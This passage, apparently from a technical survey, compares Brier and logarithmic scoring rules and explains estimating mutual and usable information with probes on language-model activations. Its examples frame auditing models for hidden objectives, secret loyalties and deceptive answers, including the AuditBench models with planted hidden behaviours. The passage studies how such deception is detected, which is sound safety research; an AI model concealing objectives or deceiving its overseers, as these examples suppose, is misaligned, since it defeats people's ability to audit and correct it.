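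Including the false answers is what breaks monotonicity. Roche and Shogenji give a case with three hypotheses, which could be three candidate hidden objectives for a model:

| Forecast | True hypothesis | First false one | Second false one | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.5766 | 1.40 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.665 | 1.32 |

Q gives the truth more probability but is less accurate by the Brier score, because so much of the remaining probability is on one false hypothesis.

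### Should the false answers count?

Roche and Shogenji treat monotonicity as the default. They grant that a forecast can mislead when its leading hypothesis is false, but say that two forecasts can be equally inaccurate even if only one misleads. They think there must be a special reason to use a score that depends on the probabilities of the false answers, and they doubt that such reasons often arise.

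In an audit, one reason is that a developer who acts on the leading hypothesis will treat the model for the wrong objective under forecast Q and for the right one under P. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a general account of why this matters. He treats the inaccuracy of a probability as a summary of the practical loss that someone should expect from relying on it, before they know which decisions they will face. He uses a theorem of Schervish to show that this always gives a proper score, and a strictly proper one if the person rules out no range of decision thresholds. Which proper score it gives depends on how likely the person thinks different decisions are and how much they expect to be at stake in each, so any proper score could be right for somebody.

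Levinstein scores a set of beliefs by adding up the scores for separate propositions, each of which someone might act on. False propositions count too, because a person can lose by betting on them. With logarithmic scores, this method penalizes a forecast for the probability it gives to each false hypothesis and for the probability it withholds from the true one. The total penalty is 2.47 bits for P and 2.55 for Q, so this additive logarithmic score agrees with the Brier score. The dispute is therefore more about locality than about logarithms. A researcher can use logarithms and still reject monotonicity, but the resulting measure of information won't be mutual information about the three-way target.

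The additive form is also safer when a forecast's probabilities don't have to add up to 1. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) points out that, under the local logarithmic score, someone who gives every proposition a probability of 1 does better than anyone else. A probe whose probabilities must add up to 1 can't exploit this, but a set of separate detectors, one for each hidden behaviour, could earn a perfect score by always reporting every behaviour.

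The best evidence for monotonicity comes from cases in which someone rules out a false hypothesis. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) collects examples from the history of science. Before the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887, a well-informed physicist might have given probability 0.48 to a stationary ether, 0.48 to an ether that the Earth drags along, and 0.04 to the true hypothesis that there is no ether. The experiment eliminated the stationary ether, which left about 0.92 on the dragged ether and 0.08 on no ether. The probability of the truth nearly doubled, yet the Brier score worsened from 1.38 to 1.69. Under the local logarithmic score, eliminating a false hypothesis of probability $c$ always improves the forecast by $-\log_2(1-c)$, which is 0.94 bits here.

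The usual reply is that the physicist was unlucky, because updating on the experiment was still the policy with the best expected accuracy. Lewis and colleagues find it hard to believe that learning the result was a mishap. One might also object that being 92% sure of one falsehood is worse than being divided between two. Lewis and colleagues answer with a milder case, in which studies rule out the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a cause of autism. The probability of the true hypothesis rises from 0.45 to 0.47 and that of the remaining false one rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the Brier score worsens from 0.555 to 0.562.

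These cases show that the Brier score is a poor measure of progress toward the truth, but it may still be a good measure of how well someone will act. If the physicist had to build a device that worked only in a dragged ether, the experiment would have made a damaging mistake more likely. Lewis and colleagues note that a simple logarithmic score avoids their counterexamples but can't support the standard proof that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and they suspect that no score does both. Losing that proof is a serious drawback for philosophers who want to derive those laws from accuracy, but not for a researcher whose forecasts already obey them.

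Uniqueness theorems also exist for the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes two sets of conditions that single it out. Leitgeb and Pettigrew require inaccuracy to increase with the ordinary straight-line distance between a set of beliefs and the truth. According to the encyclopedia, they give no reason for choosing this distance over the sum of absolute differences. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia require inaccuracy to depend on differences between probabilities. If it depends on ratios instead, their conditions allow the logarithmic score. Each result depends mostly on its premise about how to measure the gap between belief and truth, as Roche and Shogenji's result depends mostly on monotonicity.

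Forecasters have argued about locality for more practical reasons. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation because it can be read in bits and is unaffected by a smooth change of scale in the quantity being forecast. Such a change can alter how the non-local scores he considers rank forecasts. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats Selten's complaint that the logarithmic score is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If a probe gives the truth a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, its logarithmic score worsens by 6.6 bits, while its one-term Brier score worsens by only 0.02. A few confident errors or wrong labels can therefore dominate a probe's average logarithmic score.

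### Yes-or-no targets

Many questions about probes and audits have only two possible answers, such as whether a statement is a lie or whether a model has a hidden objective. Roche and Shogenji concede that their argument doesn't select the logarithmic score in these cases. All the probability that a forecast doesn't give to the truth goes to the one false answer, so the Brier score is monotonic too. They add that a researcher who uses the Brier score may run into trouble when moving to questions with more than two answers.

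The choice of score can still change which experiment looks better. In one of Levinstein's examples, a scientist who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 can run one of two experiments. The first will move that probability to either 0.75 or 0.25. The second has a 20% chance of settling whether the hypothesis is true and otherwise reveals nothing.

| Experiment | Brier reduction (one-term) | Mutual information (bits) |
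|---|---|---|
| Moves the probability to 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.189 |
| Settles the question one time in five | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The first experiment is better by the Brier score, and the second is better by the logarithmic score. Both scores are strictly proper and, for this target, monotonic, so neither of Roche and Shogenji's conditions can be used to choose between them.

Another argument favours the logarithm for yes-or-no targets. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) reports a result by Painsky and Wornell that minimising the logarithmic loss also minimises an upper bound on any loss that is smooth, proper and convex. This is a good reason to train a probe with the logarithmic loss when we don't know how the probe will be used later. It is a weaker reason to report results in bits, because a low upper bound on a loss doesn't give its actual value. The same paper says that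 a complete justification of the logarithmic loss in machine learning is still missing.

The other argument concerns what happens when one answer is in fact true. Under any strictly proper score, evidence that might change an observer's mind improves their expected accuracy. Pruss (2024), in *a feature of logarithmic scoring rule*, notes that the logarithmic score meets a stronger condition, in which the expectation is conditional on the hypothesis. Suppose an auditor gives a hidden objective a probability of 0.8, and a test will move this to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chances. If the model does have the objective, Bayes' rule makes the higher result more likely, with a probability of 0.5625. The auditor's expected Brier score on such a model is then

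$$0.5625 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4375 \times 0.3^2 = 0.045$$

compared with 0.04 without the test. On models that do have the objective, then, a sound test makes the auditor's Brier score worse on average. It improves the score overall only because of a larger gain on models without the objective. The logarithmic score improves in both groups, by 0.011 bits on the models that have the objective.

This matters for test set design. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour. If experimenters used only such models to score forecasts of whether a hidden behaviour is present, useful evidence could worsen the Brier score. They could avoid this by adding ordinary models in the proportion that the auditor's prior assumes.

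Experiments on human forecasts don't support either the Brier or the logarithmic score as a general default. Douven and Marjieh (2026), in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, used a large dataset of probability judgments to test which score best predicts whether people reach correct yes-or-no verdicts if they believe any claim whose probability passes a given threshold. No score was best at every threshold. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the truth by the length of the forecast treated as a vector, did best at lower thresholds. A relative of the Brier score with an exponent of 3 instead of 2 did best at higher ones. The Brier and logarithmic scores were rarely the best. Because the test used thresholds, it provides little evidence about which score measures closeness to the truth, but it supports Levinstein's view that the right score depends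 on what people will do with the probabilities.

### Wrong answers that are nearly right

Roche and Shogenji also exclude targets with near misses, which scoring rules don't reward. In their example, someone moves a probability of 0.7 from 1961 to 1962 for the year of John F. Kennedy's death, which was 1963. Audits often have targets like this. If a model is secretly loyal to one government, an auditor who suspects loyalty to another is nearer the truth than one who suspects flattery.

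A possible repair is to break the hypotheses into features and score those. Lewis and colleagues apply a version proposed by Dunn and by Schoenfield to Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery in the 1840s that handwashing prevented childbed fever. Semmelweis blamed particles from corpses, but the true cause was microbes. The ordinary Brier score over four hypotheses worsens after his evidence, from 1.67 to 1.96. But if only two features count, whether hands carry the disease and whether microbes cause it, the score improves from 3.26 to 1.96, because Semmelweis was right that hands carry it.

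The repair doesn't work in every case. In 1850 Foucault's measurements of the speed of light ruled out Newton's particles in favour of Huygens's waves. Newton's theory was right that light comes in discrete units, and Huygens's that it obeys a wave equation, so moving probability from one to the other brought physicists no closer to the truth on these features. The weighted score worsens from 1.31 to 1.90. In other cases, one feature depends on another. For instance, if there is no ether, it makes no sense to ask whether the Earth drags it.

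In *Scoring in Context*, Douven concludes from such differences in closeness that the right way to assess probabilities depends heavily on context. Philosophers still disagree about how to combine closeness to the truth with accuracy, and Mărginean (2026) defends a unified approach in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*. Meanwhile, an auditor can at least choose the hypotheses so that two answers count as different only if the difference matters to whoever will use the result.

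### What is lost without the logarithm

Mutual information has several convenient properties that other measures lack, including symmetry. If one answer in a hundred is deceptive and the probe flags 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones, the flag and the deception each provide 0.012 bits about the other. Under the one-term Brier score, the flag reduces expected inaccuracy about deception by 0.0002, while knowing whether an answer is deceptive would reduce expected inaccuracy about the flag by 0.0036, about 17 times as much. Symmetry lets researchers calculate from whichever side is easier. An auditor loses little else without it, because they already have the flag and want to know about the model.

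DeGroot showed that additivity over successive results does not depend on the logarithmic score, and *On the Structure of Information* (2024) extends other familiar properties of entropy and mutual information to uncertainty under a general loss.

Additivity over parts of the target does depend on the score. Suppose a model may have either, both or neither of two independent traits, each at even odds. Under the logarithmic score, learning both traits is worth 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Under the Brier score summed over all answers, each question alone has an expected inaccuracy of 0.5, but the combined question with four answers has 0.75 rather than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. An auditor can score the traits separately and add the results, but that total ignores any dependence between the traits.

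The data-processing inequality is more important because researchers use it to reason about what a network can contain. It has two halves, one about processing the target and one about processing the signal. Roche and Shogenji show with a numerical counterexample that the Brier score violates only the half about the target.

According to that half, a signal can't provide more information about a coarse question than about a finer question whose answer settles it. Suppose a model has one of six equally likely objectives, three harmful and three harmless, and a test is right 80% of the time about which group the objective belongs to. The test provides 0.278 bits about the exact objective and the same amount about the group. Under the Brier score summed over all answers, it reduces expected inaccuracy by 0.06 for the exact objective and by 0.18 for the group, so an auditor could triple the reported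 information just by merging the six answers into two. Even the one-term form gives 0.09 for the group.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) takes this half of the inequality as an axiom, requiring that processing the target never increase the benefit of a signal. It proves that, except for yes-or-no targets, only the logarithmic loss satisfies this axiom, which gives a second uniqueness result for mutual information. The axiom is reasonable when comparing amounts of information across questions with finer or coarser answers. It is less compelling when making a decision, because merging the answers changes the decision. A test that barely helps identify a model's exact objective may help a great deal in deciding whether to release the model.

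### Processing the signal

The other half of the inequality holds the target fixed. Let $Z$ be any processed version of the result $Y$, such as a flag computed from a probe's score. $Z$ can use random numbers, but it must have no connection to the target $X$ except through $Y$. Then, for every proper score,

$$R_S(X;Z) \le R_S(X;Y)$$

The proof compares two forecasts. An observer who sees $Y$ could produce $Z$ and announce $P_z$, the forecast appropriate to someone who sees only $Z$. Given $y$, the observer's own probabilities are $P_y$, whatever $z$ turns out to be. Propriety then guarantees that

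$$\sum_i P(x_i \mid y)\,S(P_y,i) \;\le\; \sum_i P(x_i \mid y)\,S(P_z,i)$$

Averaging over $y$ and $z$ gives the expected inaccuracy with $Y$ on the left and with $Z$ on the right. Subtracting each side from the prior's expected inaccuracy gives the result. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves the same result for any loss with a finite set of actions. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the familiar inequality for mutual information as the logarithmic case of a general theorem.

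Probing relies only on the principle that processing data can't add information. A probe computes its output from the activations, so the output can't provide more information about a property than the activations contain. Likewise, a network computes each layer from the one before, so the full set of activations at a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the full set at an earlier layer. Both conclusions hold under the Brier score as well as the logarithmic score.

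They do assume an observer who already knows how signals and targets are related. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that the inequality can fail for an agent who has to learn this from data. In its counterexample, the target depends on how far a number lies above or below an average that the agent doesn't know. An agent who receives the raw number has to estimate the average first, while one who receives the number with the average already subtracted can predict the target at once. The processing helps only because whoever did it knew the average. A probe trained on limited examples also has to learn the relationship from data, so it may do better on a later layer than on an earlier one even though the later layer contains no additional information about the input.

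## Estimating mutual information with a probe

To calculate mutual information directly, a researcher needs the probability of each value of the target given each possible result. When the result is a list of several thousand activations, nobody knows these probabilities, and counting cases can't estimate them because the same list almost never occurs twice. Training a probe to predict the target from the activations does produce an estimate of them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed using the probe's average error to estimate mutual information.

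### The procedure

Let $X$ be the target, $A$ the activations, and $q(x \mid a)$ the probability that the probe assigns to $x$ when the activations are $a$.

1. Calculate the target's entropy $H(X)$ from how common each value is among the cases of interest.
2. Train the probe with the logarithmic loss on one set of labelled cases, and use a second set to choose its size and other settings.
3. On a third set, which has played no part so far, average $-\log_2 q(x_i \mid a_i)$ over the cases. This average is the *cross-entropy*.
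4. Subtract the cross-entropy from the entropy:

$$\hat{I} = H(X) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(x_i \mid a_i)$$

Most software reports the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

A target with many yes-or-no entries has too many possible values for a single probe, so *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) predicts the entries one at a time. Each prediction uses the activations and the true values of the earlier entries, and the cross-entropies add up to an estimate for the whole target.

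### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Write $p(x \mid a)$ for the true probabilities. The expected cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(X \mid A)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(X \mid A)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(X \mid A)}{q(X \mid A)}\right]$$

The first part is $H(X \mid A)$, the entropy that remains once the activations are known. The second is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, written $D$ below. Subtracting both from $H(X)$ gives

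$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}] = I(X;A) - D$$

Since $D$ is never negative, the estimate is on average no higher than the mutual information, and equals it only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. This follows from the strict propriety of the logarithmic score. The Brier score is also strictly proper, so the Brier score of the base rates minus the probe's held-out Brier score is, on average, a lower bound on the expected reduction in Brier inaccuracy.

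Suppose half of a model's answers are deceptive, and the activations indicate the right verdict 80% of the time and contain no other useful information. The mutual information is 0.278 bits, as in the earlier examples. The table compares three probes that give the same verdicts with different levels of confidence.

| Probability given to the verdict | Accuracy | Expected cross-entropy | Estimated information (bits) |
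|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.786 | 0.214 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 1.340 | −0.340 |

All three probes extract all the relevant information in the activations, but the overconfident ones give lower estimates. The third estimate is negative, although mutual information can't be. *ML-PWS* (2025), which presents a method for estimating information between time series, also reports negative estimates and explains that they mean only that the bound is loose. If we adjust the third probe's probabilities to match how often it is right on cases outside the test set, its estimate rises to the full 0.278 bits.

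### What breaks the bound

The bound holds on average over test sets, so the estimate from a single small test set can easily exceed it. With ten test answers, the first probe in the table gets nine or more right 38% of the time, and the estimate is then at least 0.478 bits. If the answers are independent, the standard error is 0.25 bits with ten answers and 0.025 bits with a thousand. A thousand answers to variations on twenty prompts are not independent, so they give a much less precise estimate.

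Scoring the probe on its own training data invalidates the bound. A linear probe with 4,000 input activations and only 2,000 training examples can usually fit any yes-or-no labels perfectly, including coin tosses. For coin tosses, its training cross-entropy approaches zero and the estimate approaches 1 bit, even though the activations don't predict the labels at all. Picking the best of many probes by their test scores also inflates the estimate, but by less.

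The entropy also has to be calculated for the same population as the test set. Suppose a researcher trains on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers and takes the entropy to be 1 bit, but 95% of the test answers are honest. A probe that ignores the activations and always assigns a 5% probability to deception has a cross-entropy of 0.286 bits, so subtracting it from 1 bit gives an estimate of 0.714 bits. The entropy of the test labels is also 0.286 bits, so the correct estimate is zero.

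Researchers usually estimate the entropy from the label frequencies in their data. This *plug-in* estimate tends to be too low, which makes the result more cautious, but the error is negligible with a few dozen labels and many thousands of cases. The danger is overestimating the entropy, which happens when the target is too complex for its frequencies to be counted. *L²M* (2025) uses a language model's probabilities to estimate the information that one half of a text provides about the other. This requires estimating the entropy of the second half without the first. Most of the error comes from the first two tokens, where the paper corrects the estimate using word-sequence frequencies.

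If the two entropies are estimated with separate models, their difference can be too high or too low, so it is no longer a bound on the mutual information. *ML-PWS* avoids this by estimating both with the same learned model. Both cross-entropies are then too high, but their difference is still a lower bound.

### The case for the best-performing probe

Researchers had long preferred simple probes because they worried that a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model had learned. Pimentel and colleagues disagree. They argue that researchers should use whichever probe predicts best, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the same mutual information and the highest bound is the most accurate. Researchers should compare probes on held-out data, since a large probe trained on few examples may well do worse than a small one.

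They tested the method on multilingual BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The tests covered eleven languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. The probes predicted either a word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural network probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and scored it on test data.

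For comparison, they repeated this with representations that give a word the same vector in every sentence, including fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors. They call the difference between the two estimates the *gain*. The table gives some of their results, in bits.

| Target | Entropy | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Estimated information, BERT | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
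| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 3.38 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.71 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 2.67 | −0.13 |
| Relation, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 4.03 | 0.55 |
| Relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 0.05 |

On average, the probes recovered 88% of the entropy for parts of speech and 80% for relations. Most of this was available from the word alone. For parts of speech, BERT gave more information than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the entropy. For relations, it gave more in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of how much a model encodes about syntax, because most words aren't very ambiguous.

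The negative gains have to be errors. If BERT's vector identifies the word, anyone who has it can look up the fastText vector, so BERT's vector can't contain less information than fastText's. In Turkish, the fastText probe reached a loss of 0.23 bits, so an ideal BERT probe would do at least as well. The best of the 50 BERT probes reached only 0.36 bits, so its loss was at least 0.13 bits above the ideal, sampling error aside. Each mutual information estimate is a lower bound, but the difference between two estimates doesn't bound the true difference. This is a serious problem for comparisons between layers or models, where the differences are often about the size of this error.

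Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how much a probe's size can affect its estimate. They probed a 24-layer speech model for which of 76 words a clip contained. A linear probe gave its highest estimate in the middle layers, even though information about the word can't increase from one full layer to the next. A network with a hidden layer gave higher estimates. Treating all the model's remaining layers as part of the probe, and training them too, gave the highest. They conclude that the information was already present in a form that the linear probe could only partly extract.

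That is probably right, but the inputs to the linear probes were activations averaged over the length of the clip. One layer's average doesn't determine the next layer's, so some of the rise could be a real increase in the information those averages contain.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The worry about powerful probes goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, in which Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

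| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang see this as a reason for caution, because some of the network's accuracy on the real task may come from memorising. Reducing the network to ten units barely lowered its accuracy and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, was unreliable.

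Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't lose credit for it. They also point out that the control task removes all ambiguity, so its ideal solution is a lookup table. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task.

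The two sides also disagree about what a probe's mistakes show. The large network probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. They think this probably made the large probe a less faithful guide to the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is still less likely to mislead overall. Their aims differ, because Hewitt and Liang want to know what the model has already computed, while mutual information includes whatever an observer could compute from the activations.

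Selectivity also depends on the assumption that the activations contain no information about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. The assumption is false whenever the activations identify the word, because each word has a fixed tag, and the activations then contain all the information there is about that tag. An ideal probe that had learned the whole table of words and tags would score 100% on the control task, so its selectivity would be zero or negative. Selectivity therefore measures how much easier the real task is than the control task for a particular kind of probe, and can't be an estimate of mutual information.

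The random-tag control is still widely used, and Barez and colleagues present it as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This control is better than random tags because beating it shows that a probe isn't just detecting position.

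### Are selectivity and gain the same thing?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile the two approaches. They start by rearranging the equation for the bound:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(X) - I(X;A) + D$$

A low cross-entropy can therefore reflect either informative activations or a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. They identify these with the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. For a single set of activations, the bound holds however well the probe fits, because the probe's expected cross-entropy can't fall below $H(X) - I(X;A)$. But when a researcher compares two layers, one may have a lower cross-entropy only because the probe fitted it better.

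Both kinds of control are meant to deal with this by subtraction. If $C$ is the control label and $D_C$ the probe's divergence on the control task, then measuring selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy gives

$$I(X;A) - I(C;A) + (D_C - D) + \big(H(C) - H(X)\big)$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the activations, so $I(C;A) = 0$. The last bracket is the same for every probe. The remaining terms are the mutual information plus an error, $D_C - D$, and the error in Pimentel and colleagues' gain has the same form. Both errors are small if a probe fits the real task and the control about equally well. Nobody can check this directly, because both divergences depend on the unknown true probabilities.

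The independence assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control task because each word always gets the same label. It holds if the experimenter draws a new random label for every occurrence of a word, but then the probe can't memorise anything that would help on held-out text.

The experiment gives the argument little support. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. The rank correlations between the two criteria are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, yet they report that the criteria "highly agree". They defend this by pointing out that measuring the same criterion in accuracy and in cross-entropy gives correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. This seems better evidence that accuracy and cross-entropy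 rank probes very differently than that the two criteria agree.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes another approach to Hewitt and Liang's experiment by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to convey or learn the probe, so memorising a long table increases it.

### The invariance problem

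Pimentel and colleagues themselves raise a more basic difficulty. By the data-processing inequality, a model's activations can't contain more information about the input's label than the input does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, they can't contain less either, because the input could in principle be recovered from them. The activations and the input then have the same mutual information with the label, so an ideal probe would measure a fact about language without revealing anything about the model.

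This assumption was plausible in 2020 because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, and there is now a proof for most current designs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study models that process text from left to right, start from random weights and learn by gradient descent. They show that, under mild conditions on the model's components, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found no matches. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every position, trying possible tokens one position at a time until the activations match. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each.

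Rounding makes some difference in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no matches in Llama 3 or Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in the deeper layers. This effect is too small to make mutual information useful for comparing layers.

The proof also applies before training, so in theory a network with random weights has as much information about whether its input contains a lie as a fully trained one does. More generally, any invertible transformation of the activations leaves their mutual information with the target unchanged, though it can change a probe's estimate. For example, suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and an answer is deceptive exactly when they differ. The activations have 1 bit of mutual information with the target, but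 the best linear probe always predicts a 0.5 probability of deception, so its estimate is 0 bits. Now suppose we replace the second activation with a 1 if the two differ and a 0 if they match. This change is reversible, so the mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can now get the full bit from the second activation.

The advice to use the best possible probe is therefore self-defeating, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate of a quantity that researchers could have worked out from the text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that future work should measure how easy information is to extract. The usual measure of this is usable information, which counts only what a specified, limited family of predictors can extract from the activations.

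The problem is less severe when the unknown is a property of the model. In *Telling FIBS*, for example, the text alone couldn't show which of two identical denials was the lie. Activations from an unidentified model can contain information about which model it is, so the unknown can have higher mutual information with the activations than with the text.

### Estimates in current language models

The invariance problem affects how to interpret most recent studies that apply mutual information to newer models. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) avoids it by studying which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects, which is much coarser data than activations. In these models, each layer sends every token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The paper counts how often each set of experts occurs in a 24-layer model and estimates how much information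 one layer's selections provide about another's. Layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information with each other, while those around layer 11 share less with either the early or the late layers.

These are plug-in estimates, which tend to be too high for mutual information. If most combinations of choices appear only once in the data, one layer's choice will seem to determine the other's. The paper uses the estimates mainly to make qualitative comparisons, which is sensible as long as the bias is similar across layers.

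*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) argues against using probe loss to measure information. A probe can predict a target that is always zero with no loss, yet nothing provides information about that target. This is a good argument against comparing raw losses across targets, but subtracting the loss from the target's entropy solves the problem, since the entropy of a constant is zero. The paper's method compresses hidden states into a limited set of learned codes, without using labels, and estimates the information between codes. The paper keeps the compression and the estimator fixed and interprets the results only as comparisons.

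*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes language model training as lossy compression, while Nikolaou and colleagues call the models' representations lossless. Both claims can be true because the first paper turns each layer's vectors into probabilities over a fixed number of categories before calculating any entropy. It measures the information that survives this conversion, which can fall during training even if the exact vectors still identify every prompt.

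*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) estimates how much information a model's hidden states provide about the correct answer as the model reasons, and describes "thinking tokens" as peaks in this information. It also proves a lower bound on the model's error rate that falls as the states provide more information about the answer. But if the question has one correct answer and every hidden state identifies the text so far, each state after the question contains all the information about that answer. The true mutual information would stay constant, and any peak in the estimates would show where the estimator can detect the answer more easily.

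## Measuring what a limited reader can extract

Every full layer of a language model can have the same mutual information with a property of the prompt, yet a linear probe may read that property easily from one layer and not at all from another. To measure this difference, researchers must limit the reader. They can restrict the kind of predictor it uses, penalize it for each label it needs to learn from, or specify its beliefs and the data it has seen.

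### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the kind of predictor. They start with a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all logistic regressions. With $X$ as the target and $A$ as the activations, the reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that the family allows:

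$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f_A(X)\right]$$

Here $f_a(x)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to $x$ when the activations are $a$. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ is the lowest loss the family can reach without seeing the activations. *Usable information*, or V-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid A)$$

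The reader must be free to ignore the activations. If a predictor in the family outputs some forecast for any input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that forecast for every input. A logistic regression can ignore the activations by setting all its weights except the constant to zero. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero when the activations and the target are independent.

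Computation can create usable information. In the earlier example with two activations, a linear probe could extract 0 bits before a reversible rewrite of the second activation and 1 bit after it, because the rewrite did a step of the calculation that the probe couldn't. Xu and colleagues give decryption as another example. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

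Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, which is an advantage for probing. If a network's layers gradually turn text into a form that a simple predictor can use, usable information can rise from layer to layer while mutual information stays the same. Usable information is also asymmetric, because some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. $A$ may have a lot of usable information about $X$ when $X$ has little about $A$.

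If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information is mutual information. Another special case is the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, which is the share of a numerical target's variance that a regression explains. Suppose that each predictor announces a normal distribution with its variance fixed at ½ and chooses only the centre $\mu$. The log loss, in natural logarithms, is then $(x-\mu)^2$ plus a constant. Without the activations, the best centre is the mean, and the expected loss is the variance of $X$ plus the constant. If the centre can be any linear function of the activations, the expected loss is the variance left over after linear regression, plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

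$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to X) = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

So a researcher who reports the $R^2$ of a linear probe is already reporting usable information, divided by the variance of the target.

### Estimating usable information

Researchers estimate usable information with the same calculation they use for mutual information, and on average the result is a lower bound on both. It is easier to get close to usable information, because the researcher only has to find the best probe in the family.

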